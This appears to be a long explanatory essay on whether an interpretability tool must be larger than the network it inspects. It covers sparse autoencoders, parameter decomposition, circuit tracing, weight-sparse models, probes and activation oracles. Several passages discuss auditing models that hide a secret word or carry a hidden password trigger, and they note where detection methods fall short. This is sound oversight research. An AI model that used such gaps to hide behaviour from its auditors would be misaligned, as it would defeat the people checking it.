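A machine that searches a whole network for hidden structure needs some way to divide it into parts. The tools researchers have built for this are often much larger than the networks. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents a set of tools with more than 1 trillion parameters, for five language models with about 44 billion in total. An inspector that holds an exact copy of a network need only be slightly larger than the network, so copying does not explain a ratio of more than 20 to 1. If understanding a network really requires an inspector that much larger, the old intuition that an inspector must be larger than the network is right in practice, regardless of what the theorems allow.

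### Three features in two dimensions

The tools are large mainly because networks seem to use more features than they have neurons. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for something recognisable, such as French text or a mention of a dog. When features outnumber neurons, their directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give an example with three features and only two neurons. The two activations mark a point on a plane, and each feature is an arrow from the centre, at 120 degrees to the other two. Suppose the features are:

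- French: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- poetry: (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text has the French feature at strength 2 and neither of the others, the activations are (2, 0). A later layer can read a feature back by multiplying the activations by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adding the results. The readings are 2 for French, −1 for dog and −1 for poetry. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, which leaves the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. But nobody could find these features by looking at one neuron at a time, because the first neuron responds to all three and the second to both dogs and poetry.

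The scheme makes errors when features occur together. A French text about a dog, with each feature at strength 1, produces readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the later layer detects the right features at half their strength. If all three features are equally strong, the arrows cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart.

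Superposition therefore works only if features are rare. If each of the three appears independently in 1 per cent of texts, two or more appear together in only about 3 texts in 10,000. Most features of real text are probably rare. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a language model writing about omelettes will use its feature for eggs but probably not its feature for relativity.

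### How many features can a network use?

A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) note that the number of neurons needed to represent features can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of features. In that case, doubling the number of features takes only a fixed number of extra neurons.

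Computing with features is more demanding. Adler and Shavit proved that, for a broad class of tasks such as detecting which pairs of features occur together, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 1.4 million, ignoring constant factors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes explicit designs that get part or most of the way to this limit. One corrects errors between layers and handles around n^1.5 features (about 260,000 for 4,096 neurons), and another comes close to n².

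Trained networks may not work like these designs. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) cautions that several mechanisms could leave a layer with far fewer neurons than features, so counting them does not establish that the layer computes in superposition. Even toy examples have been hard to find. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) notes that one well-known toy network was found not to compute in superposition, but argues that a version trained with a different measure of error does.

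The number of weights is more relevant to the size of an inspector. Adler and Shavit proved that computing m features takes at least on the order of m log m weights. Ignoring constants again, the example target's 8 billion weights can compute at most about 300 million features, which is about 28 weights per feature. But the target passes 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, so writing out one feature as a direction takes 4,096 numbers. A complete list of directions could therefore be almost 150 times the size of the network.

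The list is this long because it stores each feature as a direction. If a feature means only that two others occur together, naming those two takes about 56 bits, but storing a direction takes about 65,000 bits at 16 bits per number. A long list of directions is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a short description.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a network in superposition as a compressed simulation of a larger, sparser network in which each neuron stands for one feature. Tools that undo the compression have more parts than the compressed network, just as an unzipped file is larger than the zip file.

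### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most widely used of these tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network with two layers that researchers train on the activations of another network. Let x be the list of activations at one point in the target. The autoencoder first calculates a strength fᵢ for each feature i in its dictionary, and then uses the strengths to build a reconstruction x̂ of the activations:

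fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here eᵢ is the direction that detects feature i, dᵢ is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction, and b and bᵢ are constants learned in training. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to make the following loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, with λ setting the weight of the penalty, and pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each set of activations from as few features as possible. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. Training doesn't specify which features to find, so afterwards a person or an explainer model reads the texts on which a feature was active and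 tries to identify what they have in common.

A dictionary stores two directions for each feature, each as long as the activations are wide, so a dictionary with F features for activations of n numbers has about 2nF parameters. A dictionary of about a million features for one layer of the example target would have 8.6 billion parameters, slightly more than the whole target.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate feature strengths. If a feature's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is smallest when the autoencoder outputs 0.9. Later versions avoid this. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features and need no penalty on strength. JumpReLU autoencoders set any feature below its learned threshold to zero, and their loss penalises only the number of active features. A related tool, the transcoder, approximates the computation of a block of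 the target instead of reproducing the target's activations.

### The large dictionaries of 2024 and 2025

Researchers first applied this method to large commercial models in 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dictionaries were larger than the model.

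About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues still thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete list. They judged that finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train" the model, and concluded that the field needed more efficient methods. This was an informed guess about one method, made without an estimate of how many features there were. They were also not sure that a complete list was the right goal.

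OpenAI's researchers measured how quickly the returns diminish. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, with only 7 per cent of them inactive. They also fitted a curve for the reconstruction error, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activations:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 C^−0.084

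C is the compute used to train the autoencoder as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, the error on the curve is 0.24. If the curve held far beyond the range Gao and colleagues tested, using as much compute as GPT-4's training did would reduce the error only to about 0.15. No amount of compute would bring it below 0.09, possibly because some of the activations are noise that no dictionary can capture. They also found that larger language models need more features to reach the same error. Larger dictionaries also need more training text, so on their figures for GPT-4, doubling the number of features takes about three times the compute.

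They then replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from the 16-million-feature dictionary. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

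Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covered whole models instead of single layers. It released more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features. Most of the autoencoders were for two models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and covered every layer of both. The autoencoders had hundreds of billions of parameters in total, far more than the models, but Google DeepMind reports that training them took about 15 per cent of the compute used to train the larger model, Gemma 2 9B. The figure for Gemma 2 9B excludes the compute used to produce the outputs of a still larger model from which it learned.

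The trillion-parameter release of December 2025 extended this work to models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It added tools that follow features across several layers. The number of parameters in these tools grows with the square of the number of layers. By then the same group had become less interested in improving the tools. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for the release, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that they are less excited about developing new kinds of autoencoder than about using autoencoders to trace computations and debug strange behaviour.

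### Does a huge dictionary mean a huge inspector?

The totals are larger than what an inspector needs, because the releases contain many versions of the same autoencoder. For an ordinary layer, McDougall and colleagues provide eight versions, covering two widths and two levels of sparsity for both the original model and its chat version. Lieberum and colleagues provide 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting every level of sparsity. Researchers find it useful to compare versions, but they don't need all of them to inspect one model.

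With one dictionary per layer, the size depends on how many features the researcher asks for. Gemma 2 9B passes about 3,500 numbers from layer to layer, which gives these approximate sizes:

| Features in each dictionary | Parameters in one dictionary | Parameters for all 42 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.11 billion | 4.8 billion |
| 131,072 | 0.92 billion | 39 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 7.3 billion | 308 billion |

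The narrowest set of dictionaries is about half the size of the model. Lieberum and colleagues trained the widest dictionaries for only three layers, and a set that covered every layer would be more than 30 times the model's size. Wider dictionaries reconstruct the activations better, so how large an inspector must be depends on how much error is acceptable.

Some of the extra features are also duplicates or fragments. When McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from different layers, they found many features that stood for roughly the same concept and had to develop a way to remove them. Within a single layer, a larger dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones. Gao and colleagues point out the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with a separate feature for every possible set of activations. Such a dictionary would reconstruct the activations perfectly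 without explaining them. The directions may also contain less information than their size suggests. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

However many parameters a dictionary has, it cannot contain more information about the target network than the network's own file does. It puts information already in the network into a form that is easier to read.

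A larger dictionary can also shorten the description of a single input. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Identifying one feature out of 34 million takes 25 bits, and 8 more bits could record its strength, so 300 features take about 10,000 bits. A plain list of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each takes about 65,000. The shorter description is less accurate, since the dictionaries may account for as little as 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. An inspector can read only the entries for the active features and leave the rest on disk.

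To find which features are active, the autoencoder has to test all of them. For a million features at one layer of the example target, this takes about 8.6 billion operations per token, roughly half as many as a forward pass. With a dictionary that size at each of 32 layers, it would take as many operations as about 17 forward passes. An inspector no larger than the target could do this one layer at a time, but not as fast as the target generates text.

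The best reason to think dictionaries must be large is that existing ones are incomplete. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the text, the larger a dictionary must be to contain a feature for it. Rare features may be the ones a regulator cares about most. Still, a larger dictionary would not help with a password that only one prompt in 10⁵⁰ brings out. That prompt would never appear in the autoencoder's training text, so an autoencoder of any size would not learn a feature active only on that prompt.

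### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A dictionary of activations lists what a network represents, but the weights do the computing. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts that add up to the original network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) acknowledged that the earliest version of the method required too much computation for all but tiny networks, and proposed a version that requires less. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied an improved version to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

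A layer's weights form tables of numbers, or matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which responds to one direction in the activations and outputs one direction. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, each simple matrix needs only 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, while the full matrix has 589,824. A leftover matrix, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

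Many different sets of parts add up to the same weights, so the method looks for a set in which each input needs as few parts as possible. A helper network estimates how necessary each part is for the current input. Training then weakens or removes many combinations of the parts estimated to be unnecessary, some random and some chosen to change the output most, and adjusts the parts until doing this hardly affects the output.

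Testing many combinations of parts prevents the method from producing a giant look-up table, with a separate part for each training example. Such a table could pass a test that only removed all the unnecessary parts at once. Testing many combinations would leave some of those parts on for the wrong examples, which would spoil the output.

The result had about 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. Many had a recognisable role. One responded to the word "it", and another to the beginnings of emoticons. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the process with room for half to four times as many parts, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their available features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

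Decomposing a network's weights largely avoids the growth in size. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed about 28 million of the model's weights, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. The 10,000 parts contain roughly as many numbers as the weights they replace, between 15 million and 38 million depending on which matrices the parts belong to. In the attention matrices of the second layer, the 386 parts in use contain only a quarter as many numbers as the matrices. The parts needed for one token make up 1 to 3 per cent of the decomposed weights.

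The parts are not yet an accurate substitute for the network. With all of them switched on but without the leftover matrix, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82 per cent of its training compute. With only the parts judged necessary for each token, the figure fell to between 8 and 12 per cent, similar to the 10 per cent for GPT-4's dictionary, which replaced a single layer of a much larger model. A long enough search could also find combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal ruined the output. The list of parts is also not a full explanation, because Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet worked out how the parts combine inside the network's neurons.

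Going by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, the helper network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the inspected model. They describe its design as relatively simple and expect that better ones exist, so it may not need to be this big. So far, though, parameter decomposition has needed a helper much larger than the inspected network to produce a description about the size of that network, and nobody has yet published a decomposition of a model with billions of weights.

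## Can an inspector work through a network one part at a time?

Splitting a network into parts helps a small inspector only if it can study one part without tracking all the others at the same time. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon worked out when this is possible. He imagined a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles start at widely different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room match, but the rooms take days to match each other. Once the cubicles in each room match, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

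Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only through totals or averages. He warned that complex systems without this structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because nobody could remember or calculate all the interactions. Hayek thought the mind was a system of this kind.

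Simon expected most complex systems in nature to be nearly decomposable, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers. Each builds watches with 1,000 parts. Tempus has to start again whenever the telephone interrupts him, while Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then combines them. Simon estimated that if there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption at each part, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000.) He argued that evolution has had time to produce only systems that could form from stable units.

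This argument does not apply well to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, and interrupting it does not undo the progress made so far. Researchers therefore have to look inside trained networks to learn whether they are modular.

### Counting the interactions among 100 modules

Suppose the example target consists of m modules with s weights each, and each module affects the others only through a short summary of its results. The inspector needs enough working memory for one module and the summaries of the rest. Its total work grows as m × s, the number of weights. With 100 modules, each has 80 million weights and takes up 160 megabytes. If each summary takes up one megabyte, the inspector needs 259 megabytes of working memory instead of 16 gigabytes, and it still reads each weight only once.

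If any two modules can affect each other in ways that the summaries leave out, the inspector also has to examine every pair of modules. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 modules. The inspector needs room for two modules at a time, and if it loads both for every pair, it reads the equivalent of the whole file 99 times. An inspector of the target's size needs about 4 × 10²⁰ operations to read the file once, so 99 readings take about 4 × 10²². That is roughly 6 per cent of the compute used to train the target, so checking every pair takes a lot of compute but is possible.

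Some effects may appear only when several modules act together. For example, the target might reveal its password only when three particular modules are all active. The number of groups then grows very quickly:

| What the inspector has to check | Number for 100 modules |
|---|---|
| Each module by itself | 100 |
| Every pair | 4,950 |
| Every group of three | 161,700 |
| Every group of two or more | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

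At a billion groups a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years.

How much splitting a network helps depends on how much information passes between the modules. Trying every combination for the small network with 60 inputs, each 0 or 1, would take 37 years. Suppose that network consists of six modules with ten inputs each, and a final step that combines their results. The inspector can try all 1,024 combinations for each module, or 6,144 in total. If each module passes one bit to the final step, that step adds only 64 combinations. If each passes five bits, it adds about a billion, which take a second to try. But if each passes all ten bits, the final step has as many combinations as the original network, so splitting it saves no time.

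A language model looks unpromising by this standard. Its layers all read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, through which any part of the network can affect any later part. In the example target, the stream has 4,096 numbers for each token, or about 65,000 bits. The interfaces between parts are narrow only if each part uses little of the stream.

### Tracing a single answer

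Simon suggested that "most things are only weakly connected with most other things", which he called the empty world hypothesis. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested something similar on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. They trained a dictionary of 30 million features to reproduce the outputs of the model's layers of neurons. These features form about 450 trillion pairs, but only about 235 features are active on an average token, and those form about 27,000 pairs.

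For a given prompt, the method calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers delete the weakest. This typically removes nine-tenths of the graph's features and about 20 per cent of what it explains. Many graphs still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

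In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The step that identifies the state therefore works like a module, since the researchers could swap its result and the rest of the computation still worked.

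However, the graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, and nearly every prompt they studied involved several paths at once. Parallel paths can still be separate modules. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path computes the last digit, 5, and another estimates the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features on the size path without disturbing the last-digit path.

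Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those accounts covered a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The dictionary's reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. The researchers compensate for this error with correction terms, which preserve the model's output but don't explain how it was produced. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with features and left out the corrections. The altered model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

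The method also treats as given which earlier tokens the model attends to. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered B because it had attended to option B, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year.

A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and each graph covers only one prompt. Combining the graphs into an account of the whole model is harder because the residual stream can give two features a strong connection in the weights even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out many of these meaningless connections by checking which features were active together on a large sample of text. But this filter would also discard a connection that matters only when a prompt contains a secret password.

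Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description of the model would need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". They warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their methods would be only weak evidence that it was safe. Other researchers can now repeat this kind of analysis with *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a public software library tested on models with up to 14 billion weights. Wider access to the tools does not make the graphs more complete.

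### Training a network to have few connections

Researchers can also train a network to have narrow interfaces from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code about equally well.

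One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention component then finds the mark and carries its type to the end of the text. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses nine, and an inspector could easily check all 41.

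The interfaces were much wider for a slightly harder task, deciding whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The main components of that circuit have 283 connections, and some lesser components add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task to guide the search.

They did understand the circuit well enough to predict a mistake the model would make. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the whole text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. By understanding a few components in one network, they had found a weakness in others.

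*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in such networks can also be understood individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

The main drawback is the extra compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If that ratio held for a sparse model as capable as the example target, training it would take between 7 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Some of the extra compute is due to inefficient training methods and could be reduced. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

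They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with a translator between the two sets of activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with a single mark. This suggests that the two models represent the type of mark in corresponding ways, but the ordinary model had only four layers and the task was very simple.

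### When other parts compensate

Removing part of a network to find out what it does can mislead an inspector if other parts make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-weight model while it completed factual statements. In their examples, when they removed layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the right answer and made up for part of the loss. This happened even though the model's developers had not used training methods that randomly switch off parts of a network, which could teach it to keep backups.

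The same experiments are also evidence of modularity. Apart from the layer that compensated, the other attention layers hardly changed, and McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as fairly loosely coupled. An inspector might therefore need to examine only a few layers together, if it could work out which ones.

Removing parts one at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. Eight of these are known backups for three heads that copy a name into the answer. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model placed a backup above another head only 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised this to 94 per cent. But an inspector that did not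 already know the three main heads would have 487,344 possible groups of three to consider.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing in the network is repairing itself. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights to judge whether statements were true, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal from these core neurons gradually, instead of only switching it off. Most of the other parts they tested followed a straight line:

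E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. E is the part's contribution to the right answer, "own" is the amount that does not depend on the core signal, and γ is a fixed number for each part. Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5. In the normal model the part contributes −0.3, so it works against the right answer. Without the core signal it contributes 0.2. The part follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the missing signal.

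Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 parts. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 worked against the core neurons. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the parts' contributions fairly well at strengths in between.

If this holds generally, an inspector could measure how each pair of parts interacts instead of testing every group. But in models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both changed the other parts by more than the sum of their separate effects, so measuring pairs would miss part of the interaction. The experiments also covered only one kind of task, and the researchers chose parts whose weights already linked them to words for true and false.

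### Modules that standard methods miss

When researchers cannot find modules in a network, their methods may be at fault. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on the chip that ran early Atari games. Engineers had arranged its 3,510 transistors into well-understood modules that store numbers, add them and decode instructions. Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram and a simulation that recorded every transistor's state, so they knew what a good analysis should find.

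Researchers removed each transistor from a chip in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each necessary for some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that only some of the games needed while starting up, but a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that it contained a "Donkey Kong transistor".

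Other methods were similarly misleading. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them directly controlled it. A statistical search for patterns in the activity of all the transistors found the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but did not reveal how the chip processes information. A complete wiring diagram was not enough either. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that a map of all the neurons and connections in the tiny worm *C. elegans* likewise did not by itself explain the worm's behaviour.

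The chip shows that a failure to find modules is weak evidence that none exist. It does not show that neural networks have hidden modules, because engineers built the chip from parts they could understand, and networks are not trained to have such parts. Interpretability researchers can also run better experiments than those run on the chip. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have taught them more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can do something close to this with a language model by choosing prompts that differ in only one respect, such as the type of quotation mark.

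### What a small inspector gives up

When the interfaces are narrow, a small inspector's only disadvantage is that it takes longer. It can study 100 modules one after another, while an inspector 100 times larger could study them all at once, but the total work is the same. A circuit like the one for quotation marks would be well suited to a small inspector.

If every pair of modules interacts, the small inspector also has to do more work. Dividing the target into 200 modules instead of 100 halves the memory needed to hold a pair but roughly doubles the amount the inspector has to read. An inspector with room for only a thousandth of the target at a time would have to read the equivalent of the target's whole file about 2,000 times, which would take slightly more compute than training the target did.

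If whole groups of modules interact, finding the right group can be as hard as the worst cases of circuit discovery, and a larger inspector has little advantage. An inspector that could hold all 100 modules at once would never have to load a module twice, but it would still have 1.3 × 10³⁰ groups to check.

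## How well do smaller, equal and larger inspectors do in experiments?

Inspectors larger than their targets have not consistently done best in experiments, although they should have if understanding a network required a larger inspector. The inspectors researchers have built range from about one two-millionth of the target's size to many times its size.

### Inspectors much smaller than the target

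The smallest inspector in common use is the linear probe. It multiplies each activation at one point in the target by a learned number and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

To build a probe for French, a researcher runs the target on texts in French and in other languages, records the activations x, and adjusts the numbers in w and b until the score is positive for French and negative otherwise. Multiplying the activations by the French arrow in the earlier two-neuron example was a probe of this kind. The example target passes 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, so a probe for it needs 4,097 numbers, while the target has 8 billion.

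According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations, including grammatical categories. Probes can also detect information that a model's output doesn't reveal. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, by training them further on a small, specialised set of examples. Each copy learned to use one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without stating it. Probes with about 20,000 weights in all picked the right word from the five nearly every time. However, the probes were trained and tested on activations from the same copies, so they may have learned to recognise the copy rather than the word.

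A probe can be this small because the target has already done most of the computation. Running the target takes 16 billion operations per token, and the probe adds about 8,000. The probe is also limited to one question, which a researcher has to choose in advance and illustrate with labelled examples. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the target might never use it.

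Other small inspectors look only at the target's weights and never run it. In 2020, Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues at Google trained programs to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its 4,970 weights. A few dozen summary statistics, such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer, explained about 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy. But the programs had to learn from thousands of trained networks. Training even 1,000 targets with 8 billion weights each would take about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, so this approach suits small networks, or large ones that differ only by fine-tuning that takes little compute.

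### Copies that answer questions

An activation oracle is a copy of the target that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about the target's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how it works. The researcher runs the target on some text and records its activations. The oracle then receives a prompt with a few placeholder tokens followed by a question in plain English, such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activations h are replaced by

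h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖,

where v is the list of activations from the target. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h keeps the added signal at a strength the oracle can handle.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. In most of them, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the recorded activations. This task needs no human labels, so any text can supply more examples. The rest were questions about the instructions the target had received and yes-or-no questions about a text.

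Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the training used at most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Qwen3-8B learned from about 36 trillion tokens, which by the rule of six took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. On these assumptions, the oracle used at most 1/48,000 of the target's training compute. Even leaving out attention, an inspector of this size would need more than three times the oracle's training compute to read the example target's weights once. Training an oracle takes so little compute because it starts as a copy of the target, with everything the target has learned.

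The hardest test used 20 versions of another model, Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word but never to say it. The oracle had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. It named the right word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method.

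An oracle might do well on some tasks by recovering the text that produced the activations. Millicent Li and colleagues raised this worry in 2025 and tested it with models fine-tuned on facts about invented people. The input contained only a person's name, so any other fact had to come from the model. The readers they tested did hardly better than chance. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model, reached 35 per cent. The oracles therefore recovered some information that was not in the text. But the open models answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when asked directly, so asking is still the better method for a model that isn't hiding anything.

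### When should anyone believe an oracle?

An oracle that is right 21 per cent of the time could still be useful if its users could tell which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on four oracles with 8 to 27 billion weights, which named the secret word correctly in 17 to 65 per cent of samples. The oracles' own confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not usefully distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle reported 100 per cent confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one.

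Asking the same question 20 times worked much better. In that pair, the right answer appeared in 75 per cent of the repeated samples and the wrong one in 10 per cent. Having the oracle score each of 20 possible words worked better still. This raised accuracy on every oracle, more than doubling it in some cases, because the oracle could no longer answer with a generic word like "secret". But the researcher has to list the possible words in advance, which a regulator looking for an unknown password can't do.

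Results also depend heavily on where in the target the activations come from. For one oracle, Torrielli and colleagues got 6 per cent accuracy with activations from halfway through the target and 41 per cent with those from three-quarters of the way through.

Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles did worse when they were trained on the very model they were meant to inspect. They compared three kinds of oracle on models that had learned to hint at a secret word. Oracles trained on the original model, before it had any secret, named the word 94 per cent of the time. The figure was 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same secret. The differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss the secret.

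Probes could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had received the information but left it out of its answer. This is probably because a trace of the word was present during training whatever the right answer was, so training never rewarded the oracle for reporting it. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the target solves this if the target learned the secret in fine-tuning, but if it learned the secret in its original training, there may be no earlier version of comparable ability without it.

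### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An oracle has to be asked a question, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two models together at Anthropic. The first, a full copy of the target, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. This second model is a copy of the target cut off at the layer the activation came from, which was two-thirds of the way through in most of their tests. For the example target, the two models together would have about 13 billion weights.

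They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error from always guessing the average)

The models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. A perfect score is probably impossible, because a 500-token description can carry at most about 8,500 bits, while a list of 4,096 activations takes up about 65,000.

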